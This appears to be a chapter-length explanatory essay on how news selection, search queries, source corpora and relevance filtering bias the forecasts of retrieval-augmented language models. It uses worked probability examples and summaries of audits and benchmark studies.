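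Counting only the reports means assuming that silence is equally likely whether or not the event is coming. For most news, that assumption is less plausible than a rough guess about how thousands of editors choose their stories, even if developers can't know for sure.

In the coup example, suppose the newspaper reports a fraction r of warnings. Each silent day has a likelihood ratio of (1 − 0.6r) / (1 − 0.2r). The probability of a coup is 12% if r is 0.9, 29% if r is 0.7 and 72% if r is 0.2. It is below 50% whenever r is at least 0.5, so a reader who knows only that the newspaper reports at least half of all warnings can reject the 81% answer.

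If a reader thinks two rules equally likely, the correct method is to average the probability of the reports under the two rules, once assuming a coup and once assuming no coup, and then take the ratio of the two averages. Suppose that r is either 1 or 0.5, which give final probabilities of 6% and 49%. The correct method gives 14%. Averaging the two final probabilities gives 27%, which is wrong because the reports are also evidence about the rule. The correct answer is closer to 6% because a coup was unlikely to begin with, and without one, a newspaper that reported only half the warnings would rarely have printed four.

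To estimate r, a developer could take past events with a good independent record and count how many of the recorded warnings the press reported at the time. In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, the economist Robin Hanson asked for this kind of information about doctors, lawyers, parents and teachers, whose testimony is also selected.

A system's own selection is easier to study, because developers can record it. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored documents from −1 to 1 by which side of a question they supported. They then tried to estimate the average score of a fixed collection from the few documents an agent opened. Their method predicts a score for every document, then uses the opened ones to correct the predictions. It gives more weight to opened documents that the agent was unlikely to open, because each represents others that the agent did not open.

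In a test with a public research agent on 36 tasks, the method had an average error of 0.229, compared with 0.573 for a simple average of the opened documents. Most of the gain came from the predictions, which had an error of 0.240 on their own. The method requires a known collection of documents, so it can't correct for events that no journalist covered.

If the agent had no chance of opening some documents, Xiao and colleagues report a range instead. Suppose the documents it could open make up 80% of the collection and have an average score of 0.5. The other 20% could all score −1 or all score 1, so the average for the whole collection is between 0.2 and 0.6, which is positive in either case. If the agent could open only 60% of the collection, the range would be −0.1 to 0.7, so the average could be negative or positive.

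Sometimes a lack of reports doesn't justify correcting a belief. Reports take time to appear. In the simulated data of *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025), events were less likely to be reported on weekends and holidays, so a Sunday with few reports might be only weak evidence that few events occurred. Or nobody may be watching. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a regulator that may lack the staff to inspect firms. In some of its cases, a run of months without an audit changes the estimate of the regulator's capacity but not of the firm's compliance. Similarly, if reporters have left a region, a lack of news from it may reflect only their absence.

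An empty search result is ambiguous in the same way. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) includes a forecast in which a model became more confident because there was no recent news about a company's leadership. The added confidence is reasonable only if a search had taken place and would probably have found such news if there were any.

A cautious default is to treat missing reports as uninformative, as a compliance-monitoring system in *Rule-State Inference (RSI)* (2026) does. The paper acknowledges that this assumption fails when someone withholds information strategically. Then even the direction of the correction may be unclear. If editors report every warning when a coup is coming but only half of them otherwise, perhaps because tension makes each sign more newsworthy, the four reports imply a probability of 34%. If a government planning the coup suppresses 70% of the warnings, and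 the press reports all of them when there is no plot, the probability is 4%, slightly below the starting probability. A reader who can't tell which is happening has no basis for a single corrected figure and should give the whole range.

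## Choosing the sources and writing the searches

In the coup example, a newspaper's editors set the selection rule. People who build retrieval systems add their own rules, two of which take effect before the software ranks any articles. The builder chooses the corpus, and either the builder or the model writes the queries. If an article is outside the corpus, or no query matches it, no later step can retrieve it.

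### What a search can reach

The Berkeley forecasting system searched two news services for articles in English. The agent in Free Systems' *Can AI Reason About Politics?* searches GDELT, a database covering tens of thousands of news, government, NGO and blog sites in more than 100 languages. Commercial chatbots usually search the open web.

A news service returns dated articles from known publishers, which makes it easier to test a system on past events. But it contains few of the statistics and official records that a forecaster needs for a base rate. The open web has more of both, but anyone can publish anything on it.

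Publishers also affect what a corpus contains. They can ask AI companies not to crawl their sites, put articles behind a paywall, or license their text to one company and not another. A system may then lack a newspaper's reporting, or have only headlines and opening lines, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the stories.

It is hard to tell from outside how much this matters. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025) compared the news that three AI models returned with Google News results. All three showed the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* less than Google News did. The researchers didn't test why, but blocked crawlers are one possible reason. The *Guardian*'s owner had announced a partnership with OpenAI three months before the audit, so a commercial deal doesn't seem to guarantee a place in the results. However, the researchers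 used OpenAI's developer interface, which may not search the same material as ChatGPT.

A corpus can be huge and still contain very little on a particular question. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, argues in Lawfare that a few unreliable sites can have a large influence when mainstream coverage is thin or scattered across languages.

In October 2026, the American broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT which U.S. House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the "most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to a site called the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. The site looked like a local newspaper but had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. NPR couldn't find out who ran it.

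ChatGPT's statement about the plan may well have been accurate. But McCann may have had the most detailed published plan partly because somebody had set up a site to publicise his positions, and fact-checking the statement wouldn't reveal that.

A search of the open web doesn't have to return sites that pose as local news. According to Huo's NPR report, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026), Google's products avoided promoting them.

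### How a query can presuppose its answer

Suppose a system has to forecast whether a ceasefire will collapse by the end of June, and the prior probability is 20%. The corpus contains 100 articles on the ceasefire, each reporting either a violation or a quiet day. Each article has a 60% chance of reporting a violation if a collapse is coming, and a 30% chance if not. For simplicity, the articles are independent, and the system reads only the first ten results.

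| Query | First ten results | Estimate if they were a random sample | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ceasefire violations" | 10 violations | 99.6% | 20% |
| "ceasefire holding" | 10 quiet days | 0.1% | 20% |
| "ceasefire" | 6 violations, 4 quiet days | 63% | 63% |

If the plain query returns a random ten articles, the likelihood ratio is 2⁶ × (4/7)⁴, or about 6.8, which raises the probability to 63%. A model that also treated the results of the query "ceasefire violations" as a random sample would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But a corpus of this size would almost certainly contain ten reports of violations and ten of quiet days whether or not a collapse was coming, so finding either set is no evidence for or against a collapse.

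The useful figure is the total number of matching articles. A reader would expect about 60 reports of violations if a collapse were coming and about 30 if it weren't.

People often write search queries that lean one way without meaning to. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs on six subjects and then wrote a search term to learn more about each. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis judged which terms leaned one way, and the share ranged from 9% for future crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. The terms tended to lean towards what people already believed, but the correlations were weak, from 0.13 to 0.24.

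In another study, participants chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. The correlation was 0.34, although only 8% said they had been looking for confirmation.

The researchers then assigned search terms at random, so that existing beliefs couldn't explain the outcome. The 1,658 participants searched Google for a term such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad" and then gave their opinions. The groups given opposing terms ended up 0.29 standard deviations apart on crime rates and 1.39 apart on nuclear energy, with the other four subjects in between. In a follow-up about caffeine, the researchers assigned different terms but showed everyone the same results. The groups' beliefs didn't differ, which showed that the different results, rather than the wording of the terms, had caused the earlier shift.

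Answers from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, had a similar effect. Each person read its response to one of two opposed queries, and the two groups' views on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy ended up about half a standard deviation apart, even though the responses acknowledged the other side.

Asking people to search again didn't weaken the link between their original and final beliefs. Another group had to consider, before searching, how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs. This reduced the gap in beliefs about caffeine from 1.67 points to 0.87 on a seven-point scale.

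A model that writes its own searches can run into the same problem because of how the question is worded. "Will McCarthy resign?" mentions only one of two outcomes, and a query based on it will probably include the word "resign". The search then favours articles that discuss resignation, and few journalists write stories reporting that a politician is still in office. The Berkeley system was vulnerable to this because it searched for the question itself as well as the six queries that GPT-4 wrote.

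Leung and Urminsky didn't test queries written by models, and there is much less evidence on whether those queries favor the answers the models would give without searching. A direct test would give a model the same question in opposite forms, such as "Will the ceasefire collapse?" and "Will the ceasefire hold?", and compare the searches it writes.

### What election questions led models to read

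The most detailed record of what deployed models search for comes from a study of the 2026 US midterm elections. For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five leading models the same open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races every day from 17 October to 3 November. They collected more than 15,750 answers, about five for each model, race and day, and traced what the models searched for, found and cited.

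Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini mostly searched for the candidates' positions and hardly ever for polls. Grok searched for almost everything, including the candidates, the main issues and how to vote.

The models' citations differed as much as their searches. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either kind. More than half of its citations were to news, and it also cited Wikipedia and polls. The most cited news outlet was AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the *New York Times* for Grok. Some models cited Kalshi, a prediction market, more often than any site that combines polls.

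When two models answered the same question on the same day, most pairs shared less than 10% of their sources. The choice of chatbot could therefore affect which considerations a voter saw. An answer based on polls would probably focus on who was winning, and one based on campaign sites would rely on the candidates' descriptions of themselves.

Yahoo republishes other outlets' stories, so two models can cite different pages that contain the same report. The small overlap therefore doesn't mean that the models had independent information. Some of the variation may also come from chance, and counting the sources that two runs of the same model share would help show how much.

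### How the models compare with a news search

Minici and colleagues' audit is older and used smaller models, but it has a baseline, the top ten results on Google News. Every day for a week in May 2025, the researchers asked each model for the ten latest articles on each of 24 subjects, from the Gaza war to sea-level rise, and compared its answers with those results.

| System | Average number of outlets per subject | Share of results from news sites |
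|---|---|---|
| Google News | 19.8 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.2 | 82% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.1 | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.1 | 94% |

Each model drew on fewer outlets than Google News, although Gemini's shortfall could be due to chance. GPT-4o mini's results were also more concentrated in a few outlets, with a Gini index of 0.78 across all subjects, compared with 0.61 for Google News. The index is 0 when every outlet appears equally often and approaches 1 as a single outlet takes all the results.

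Minici and colleagues also rated the outlets' politics on a scale from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right). The outlets that Claude and GPT-4o mini chose were slightly to the right of those on Google News, and Gemini's were slightly to the left, all within about 0.2 points. Earlier audits cited in the paper found that Google's selection of news leaned left, so a model's outlets could be to the right of Google News and still be balanced, or even lean left.

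The reliability results depended on whose ratings were used. According to the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check, Claude chose slightly less factual outlets than Google News did, and GPT-4o mini chose clearly more factual ones. According to a list that Wikipedia's editors maintain, all three models chose more reliable outlets than Google News did.

Claude's results in 2025 included unusually many official and campaigning organisations, such as the White House, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Human Rights Watch. In the 2026 election study, GPT often cited government sites and Claude almost never did. The models had changed by then, and asking for the latest news is a different task from asking about a Senate race. Builders therefore can't assume that a model will keep the same source preferences after an update or on another task.

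A change of this kind occurred during States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of voter information in six American states. Around 2 February 2026, Google's AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links, more often for some subjects than others. In nearly 1,000 responses from autumn 2025 and winter 2026, States United found that ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website 39.4% of the time and Google's AI 55.6%. Wikipedia accounted for 12.3% of the 3,481 links in the main study.

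The LLM Election Observatory at MIT tracks such changes by asking several chatbots a fixed set of election questions every few days. The researchers vary details such as the user's location and party to see how the answers change (Abazorius, 2026, *Q&A*). Visitors to the project's public dashboard can look up how a model answered a question on a particular date.

### Partisan sites that look like local news

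In September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts published an audit in *Politico* of how often chatbots cite partisan sites that resemble local newspapers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that the analysts collected 168 answers from seven chatbots, using prompts related to six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. At least one such site appeared in 48.2% of the answers, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. Thirteen of the answers (7.7%) mentioned no source in their wording except a partisan site.

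The rate was 70.8% for ChatGPT, 54.2% for both Copilot and Perplexity, 50% for Claude, 41.7% for Gemini, 37.5% for Meta AI and 29.2% for Grok. Each percentage is based on 24 answers, so Claude was only one answer behind Copilot. The ranking in the middle of the list could easily change in another test.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often during the period, so the gap may reflect the number of pages available to the chatbots rather than a political preference.

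NewsGuard benefits from public concern about unreliable sources because it sells source ratings, including a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays them inside ChatGPT and Gemini. A bigger problem for interpreting the 48.2% is that the analysts built their prompts around known partisan sites. The audit shows that chatbots will cite these sites without a warning, but not how often they do so when ordinary voters ask questions.

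State-controlled media present a similar problem for questions about foreign affairs. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check* reports that about 15% of all answers, and 35% of those on foreign policy, cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet. A state outlet can be a reasonable source for its government's position, but Claude also cited China's *Global Times* when asked what form of government the United States has.

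### What a count of citations can't show

All these audits rely heavily on citations because outsiders can see them. But a model typically reads more pages than it cites, and the uncited ones can still affect its answer. For example, a model might read five pessimistic articles about a ceasefire, give a more pessimistic answer because of them, and cite only the official text of the agreement. To detect this, a developer needs a log of every page that entered the context.

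Citations also don't show whether a source changed the answer. A model may cite ten pages for names and dates but take its conclusion from an eleventh, or from its training. Wheeler (2026), a blogger, describes an informal test in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*. He told ten chatbots to read polls, betting markets and his own election model, and all ten predicted that Democrats would win the Senate. Without the polls, six predicted that Republicans would keep it. This is a crude ablation, but it shows the influence of the polls better than links to them would.

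An audit can also mislead if it reports only the share of answers that cite a partisan site. If every citation has a 5% chance of being to such a site, a chatbot that cites five pages per answer will cite at least one in 23% of its answers (1 − 0.95⁵), while a chatbot that cites fifteen will do so in 54%. The second chatbot looks more than twice as bad, although both choose their sources equally well. The audit should therefore also report the share of all citations that are to partisan sites.

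Even the name on a citation can be wrong. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket's AI is feeding users fabricated information* describes an AI-written note that told users of Polymarket, a prediction market, that the *Financial Times* had reported a deal between the United States and Iran. The note linked to a site in a pro-Russian influence network. Counting sources by name instead of by link would therefore have credited the citation to the *Financial Times* rather than the influence network.

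Two answers can cite the same sources and still favour different sides. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a test with 160 American ChatGPT users just before the midterms. Each participant asked the same election questions in their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges then rated the slant of each answer without knowing whether memory had been on.

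With memory on, the answers moved towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone, and attribute the slant to what the answers emphasised. The effect is small and the results are preliminary, but counting citations alone would not have revealed it. Minici and colleagues described sixteen kinds of user to the models and also found no significant change in the choice of outlets. They didn't examine whether the emphasis of the answers changed.

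Respectable citations also don't guarantee a correct answer. Forum AI reported, in a statement quoted in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried factual errors.

### Choosing a corpus and a set of queries

To keep out sites like the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, a builder can restrict the search to an approved list of publishers. This works well against impostors, but it makes the system depend on the judgment of whoever wrote the list. Such judgments can differ, as they did in Minici and colleagues' audit, where the two ratings disagreed about Claude's sources. The list also doesn't help with subjects that every approved publisher neglects, such as heart disease.

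For forecasting, it is usually better to add a different kind of source. Election results, court records, casualty databases and official statistics are published whether or not an editor finds them interesting, and they can supply the base rate that news articles leave out. A sensible compromise is to search news from a fairly broad list, block known impostors, and search records separately so that news articles don't displace them in the results.

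The case for searching in several languages is strongest for events in places where few English-speaking reporters work, because local journalists may cover the quiet days that foreign correspondents skip. In a war, however, the additional outlets may belong to a country that is fighting, which is one reason to test the effect of adding Ukrainian sources to English news before assuming that it removes a bias. Queries also need careful wording. In Russian, a search for "special military operation" and one for "war" will tend to find different publications, although both refer to the invasion of Ukraine.

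Running queries that favor opposite answers is the simplest protection against a one-sided search. In one of Leung and Urminsky's experiments, the search engine alternated the results for a person's own term with those for "caffeine health risks and benefits". Average beliefs about caffeine became half a point more positive on a seven-point scale, and participants found the mixed results as useful and relevant as the ordinary ones. The researchers measured whether beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate. In Biz New Orleans' *Tulane study reveals online searches reinforce bias*, Leung says researchers still need to find out when broader results would expose people to more inaccurate content.

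Opposed queries also create a balance that may not exist in the corpus. In the ceasefire example, searching for both "ceasefire violations" and "ceasefire holding" would return ten articles of each kind whether or not the ceasefire was about to collapse. The even split is therefore no evidence of a collapse, and the estimate should stay at 20%. A model that treated the twenty articles as a random sample would instead multiply the odds by (8/7)¹⁰, or 3.8, and answer 49%, which is wrong but much better than 99.6% or 0.1%.

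A builder can reduce the error by adding a neutral query, recording how many articles match each search, and searching separately for how often ceasefires of this kind last. The extra searches take time and money, and their results still have to fit into the context. In the Berkeley system, seven searches on two services could return up to 140 articles, but the context had places for only fifteen.

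## Ranking and filtering articles by relevance

The Berkeley system filled those fifteen places by scoring how relevant each article was to the question. Systems commonly use two kinds of score. Software can compute a measure of similarity that takes little compute, even for millions of articles, and a language model can then read and rate the best candidates.

### Similarity between a question and an article

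An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things have vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between a question q and a document d is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|).

To get q · d, the software multiplies each number in q by the matching number in d and adds up the results. The length of each vector, |q| or |d|, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

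Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and few of those numbers have a meaning that anyone can name. Suppose a vector has only three, which measure how much a text concerns a ceasefire, its collapse, and historical statistics. The question "Will the ceasefire collapse by the end of June?" might be (3, 4, 0). An article in which analysts speculate about a collapse might be (4, 3, 0), and a table of how long past ceasefires lasted might be (2, 1, 2).

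The speculative article has a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and the table has 10 / (5 × 3) = 0.67. The article ranks higher, although a forecaster would probably learn more from the table.

### Rating articles from one to six

In the Berkeley system, GPT-3.5 rated articles for relevance from 1 ("irrelevant") to 6 ("most relevant"), and the system discarded any rated 3 or lower. Halawi and colleagues didn't try to optimize this threshold, though they tuned several other settings for forecasting accuracy. For example, they found that fifteen summaries in order of relevance gave the best score, and twenty did about as well.

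They cut the cost of rating by about 70% by showing the rater only each article's title and first 250 words. They tested this shortcut on 169 articles, using GPT-4's ratings of the full texts as the standard. The shortcut kept 73% of the articles that GPT-4 considered relevant, and 65% of what it kept was relevant. For every 100 relevant articles in the pool, it let in about 39 irrelevant ones. A cosine threshold that also kept 73% of the relevant articles would have let in about 62.

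The 27% loss could matter for forecasting because news stories usually open with the latest development and leave the background until the end. If an article's last paragraph mentions that most earlier truces survived such incidents, the rater never sees that sentence.

How often a document's opening contains the answer varies between collections. *SAGE* (2026) reports that on one research benchmark, for 86.5% of queries, the answer appeared in the first 512 tokens (word fragments) of at least one correct document. Documents in *SAGE*'s own collection are about twice as long, and the evidence in them is more spread out.

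Ratings can still be unreliable even when the model reads the full text. Yu, Li and Zuccon (2026) found in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* that language models consistently overrated passages that didn't meet the searcher's need, often with high confidence. The ratings could also change a lot with a passage's length and surface wording. A threshold of 4 may therefore be stricter with one rater than with another.

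### Why a relevant article can be weak evidence

The Berkeley rating prompt is for rating an article's relevance to the question, not its reliability or how much it should change the forecast. An accurate article can be entirely about the question and still have a likelihood ratio close to 1. For example, analysts speculate about the collapse of almost every ceasefire, including those that last, so an article reporting such speculation gives a forecaster very little evidence about whether a ceasefire will collapse.

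A relevance filter can also miss useful evidence. A table of past ceasefires may not mention the present one, and evidence that a ceasefire is holding often comes from stories about something else, such as a school reopening. Hardly anyone publishes an article reporting that a ceasefire held that day, so the filter has nothing to score for quiet days, even though, as the coup example showed, they can cancel out most of the alarming reports.

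Some researchers distinguish relevance from utility. The tutorial *Beyond Relevance* (2026) defines utility as how much a document improves the model's answer, and notes that utility can depend on the model and on the other documents in the context.

A document's relevance to a question can differ widely from its usefulness in answering it. *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment in which models received one document containing the answer, along with four others that were either search results or random documents. When only one of the two sets led to a correct answer, it was the set with random documents about three-quarters of the time.

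A better relevance score won't necessarily produce a better answer, and *The Distracting Effect* (2025) suggests why. Passages on the right subject that don't help answer the question can mislead a model, and unhelpful passages are more distracting when they come from a stronger retriever or rank higher in the results. This isn't a reason for developers to add random articles to a forecast.

### What else raises a similarity score

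Similarity scores also depend on features of a text that have little to do with its subject. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of documents that differed in one respect, using 250 factual questions for each test. Embedding-based retrievers gave higher scores to documents that were short, put the key fact at the beginning, repeated the name from the question, or spelled that name the way the question did.

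They then combined several of these features in a document that didn't contain the answer, and paired it with one that did. One question asked who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. The misleading document repeated the title and said the game had received mixed reviews. The other document named the publisher, but in the middle of sentences about a town in Nigeria. Across 250 such pairs, the eight retrievers chose the document with the answer 0.4% to 8% of the time. Few real articles are as awkward as these, so the failure rate in ordinary searches should be much lower.

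The preference for early text comes partly from training. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) reports that models trained on examples with the relevant passage at the beginning scored early passages highest, while those trained on examples with it at the end favoured late ones. Training on examples where the relevant passage's position varied evenly made the scores much more even.

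Developers can also use a ranking method that is less sensitive to where the relevant text appears in a document. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) found that moving this text later hurt the performance of embedding models but had little effect on BM25, an older method based on matching words, or on rerankers, which process the question and the document together.

Some retrievers also favour machine-written text. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared human-written passages with machine-written versions of the same content in 14 datasets. Five retrievers trained mainly on human relevance labels favoured the machine-written versions in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset, although a few of the differences could be due to chance. General-purpose embedding models had mixed results. BGE, from the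 family that Lu and Zhang used in their forecasting study, favoured machine-written text in seven datasets and human-written text in the other seven.

The researchers think the preference for machine-written text comes from the relevance labels used in training. Passages that people had marked as relevant tended to be more predictable to a language model than other passages, and machine-written text is also more predictable. When they trained three other retrievers on relevance labels, all three shifted towards machine-written text.

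In a news search, these preferences could put a short alert that repeats the question's words above a long analysis with the useful history near the end. The experiments didn't use forecasting questions, so it's uncertain how often this happens in practice.

### A strict and a loose threshold

Suppose a search for the ceasefire question returns ten articles. The ratings and likelihood ratios below are invented, and the articles are independent.

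| Article | Rating | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts discuss whether the truce could collapse | 6 | 1 |
| A minister threatens to end the truce | 6 | 2 |
| Shells land near the border | 5 | 2 |
| Talks on extending the truce stall | 5 | 1.5 |
| Monitors count fewer violations than last month | 4 | 0.5 |
| A prisoner exchange goes ahead | 4 | 0.5 |
| A border market reopens | 3 | 0.67 |
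| A study finds that 20% of similar truces collapsed in a similar period | 3 | Gives the base rate |
| Schools near the border start a new term | 2 | 0.75 |
| Supermarkets call a "ceasefire" in a price war | 1 | 1 |

Starting from the 20% base rate, all ten articles together imply a 16% chance of collapse. Keeping only articles rated 3 or higher gives 20%, the Berkeley threshold of 4 gives 27%, and a threshold of 5 gives 60%. The threshold of 5 also discards the study, so a model that doesn't know the base rate might start from 50% instead and arrive at 86%.

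The strict filter is biased here because articles that mention trouble have higher ratings than articles that suggest calm. If both kinds had the same range of ratings, a strict filter would discard useful information but wouldn't consistently push the forecast in one direction. A developer can check for this bias by comparing a sample of the discarded articles with those the filter kept.

A looser threshold also has drawbacks, because the system has more articles to summarize and more irrelevant ones get through. It may make no difference if the context is already full. With room for only four summaries, the system would show the model the same top four articles under either threshold, and the forecast would still be 60%.

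### 500 forecasts from genuine news

Lu and Zhang used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-8B, as forecasters in a copy of the Berkeley pipeline. The models read real news selected this way from a corpus of 17.4 million English-language articles by about 10,600 publishers. For each of the 500 questions, the system searched the articles crawled in the previous 60 days for those most similar to its queries.

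| Forecaster | Brier score | Average forecast | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no news | 0.159 | 33% | 0.707 |
| Qwen with news | 0.250 | 49% | 0.722 |
| Qwen with news, cautious version | 0.184 | 39% | 0.744 |
| Hermes, no news | 0.192 | 42% | 0.719 |
| Hermes with news | 0.226 | 48% | 0.750 |

Only 15% of the events happened. Answering 15% to every question would have scored 0.127, better than any of these forecasters. Market prices scored 0.074.

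AUC measures how well a forecaster ranks the questions. It is the probability that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. News slightly improved the ranking but made the Brier score worse. Only about 75 of the events happened, so the improvement in ranking could be due to chance.

The Brier scores worsened almost entirely because the average forecasts rose. The Brier score equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. For Qwen, the squared average error rose from (0.33 − 0.15)² = 0.032 to (0.49 − 0.15)² = 0.116. That increase of about 0.083 accounts for most of the 0.091 rise in the Brier score. For Hermes, the increase in squared average error accounts for the whole rise.

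The larger rise mentioned earlier, from 20% with no documents to 46% with three to five, seems to come from comparing different sets of questions, since Qwen averaged 33% without news across all 500 questions.

To test whether the higher forecasts came from what the articles said or just from having more of them, the researchers added five placebo articles to each question, all balanced articles on the subject. Average forecasts rose by a further 3 to 7 percentage points, and all three Brier scores got worse.

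One possible explanation is that a balanced article makes an unlikely event look more likely than it is. If an event has a 15% chance, an article that gives equal space to both outcomes makes it look closer to 50%. For instance, the placebo article about whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent described subpoenas and a shortfall in Tether's reserves.

The cautious version of Qwen did much better, but it differed from the ordinary version in several ways. Its instructions stated that most such questions resolve No and that coverage of a possibility isn't evidence that it will happen. It also used a relevance threshold of 5 instead of 4, and at most five documents instead of ten. The study doesn't show how much each change contributed, so it isn't good evidence for a stricter threshold. The ordinary version's score also improved, from 0.250 to 0.222 (lower is better),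 when it forecast from each document separately.

Most of the study concerns articles planted to mislead forecasters, which shifted the forecasts much further than the placebo articles did.

### When news helps and when it misleads

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* tests four larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 25 questions in each of six categories, with and without up to ten news snippets. The table shows the four models' average accuracy.

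| Category | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Accuracy across all six categories fell from 64% to 62%. One question changes a single model's accuracy by four percentage points, so the smaller changes mean little.

The researchers illustrate three kinds of error, one of which is giving recent headlines too much weight. A model correctly answered No when asked whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on 13 June, but switched to Yes after reading that the index was near record highs and that strategists had raised their targets. In an example of another kind, headlines saying that tariffs on China were "likely" to reach 150% led a model to forecast that they would exceed that level by the end of June. Without news, it had correctly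 answered No with 85% confidence.

The third error came from the search results. The question was whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. Most of the snippets were about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model changed its correct answer because registration for the show opens earlier. A rater given the full question might have caught this mistake, but it would have had no obvious reason to reject the articles about tariffs or the stock market.

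Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindcast*, found a similar problem with Reddit posts. Their entertainment questions mostly asked whether a given song would top the Billboard chart, and nearly all resolved No. Without retrieval, models usually stayed near that base rate. With retrieval, they treated fans' excitement about upcoming songs as evidence for Yes. Across eight models, retrieval caused a net loss of 31 correct answers on entertainment questions but a net gain of 16 on sports questions.

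### Whether newer models are more sceptical

Lu and Zhang acknowledge that larger models may be more sceptical of what they read, and some of the evidence supports this. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, GPT-5's accuracy held steady or rose in every category when it received news, while each of the other models got worse in at least three.

Tests on newer models have also found that search usually helps. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten frontier models on 150 prediction markets at five points in each market's life. Web search improved every model's overall score but worsened results in 12% of the combinations of model and time point. In *WorldReasoner* (2026), search raised average accuracy from 58.7% to 68.8%.

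The most recent test, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), gave eight recent models 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, and retrieval improved all eight. When the paper's index is converted to Brier scores, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 0.209 to 0.173, while the weakest model's fell from 0.247 to 0.233. Retrieval helped more than average on technology and culture questions, although it had hurt performance in similar categories in the 2025 study. Better models could explain the difference, but so could these models' ability to search the web and read company pages.

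The newer models still made some of the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues counted the questions on which the models' average Brier score was worse than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%. Retrieval lowered 41 of these scores to 0.25 or less, pushed 11 others above 0.25, and left 76 above it. In one case, several models relied on a launch date circulating on social media instead of a newer official statement. In another, they applied one coin's production schedule to a different coin. In a third, retrieval repeated the error of box-office forecasters, who had all overestimated a film's opening.

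Better scores with retrieval don't necessarily mean a model is more sceptical. Across the eight models, the gain from retrieval correlated strongly with how many pages a model read (0.83) and only weakly with its accuracy without retrieval (0.24). Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without retrieval, but it read less than one page per question and gained less than most others.

Retrieval does not always make a small model's forecasts worse. In *Hindcast*, it improved the score of Qwen3-8B, which is about the size of Lu and Zhang's models, from 0.261 to 0.213. But Ye and colleagues selected questions for which Reddit contained strong evidence for the correct answer, which favours retrieval. They also balanced the set so that about half the events happened, whereas only 15% happened in Lu and Zhang's set. An upward shift in forecasts therefore does far less damage on the balanced set.

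The evidence therefore makes it unlikely that news harms current large models as much as it harmed Lu and Zhang's. But the upward shift may remain, because a model's overall score can improve while its forecasts of unlikely events stay too high. To find out, developers would need to calculate a model's average forecast with news and without it, and compare each average to the share of events that happened.

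## Summarizing the articles

After the relevance filter chooses the articles, many systems summarize them for the forecasting model. Halawi and colleagues did this because models at the time could take in only a limited amount of text. Many current models have room for fifteen full articles, so the stronger reason to summarize is now often cost.

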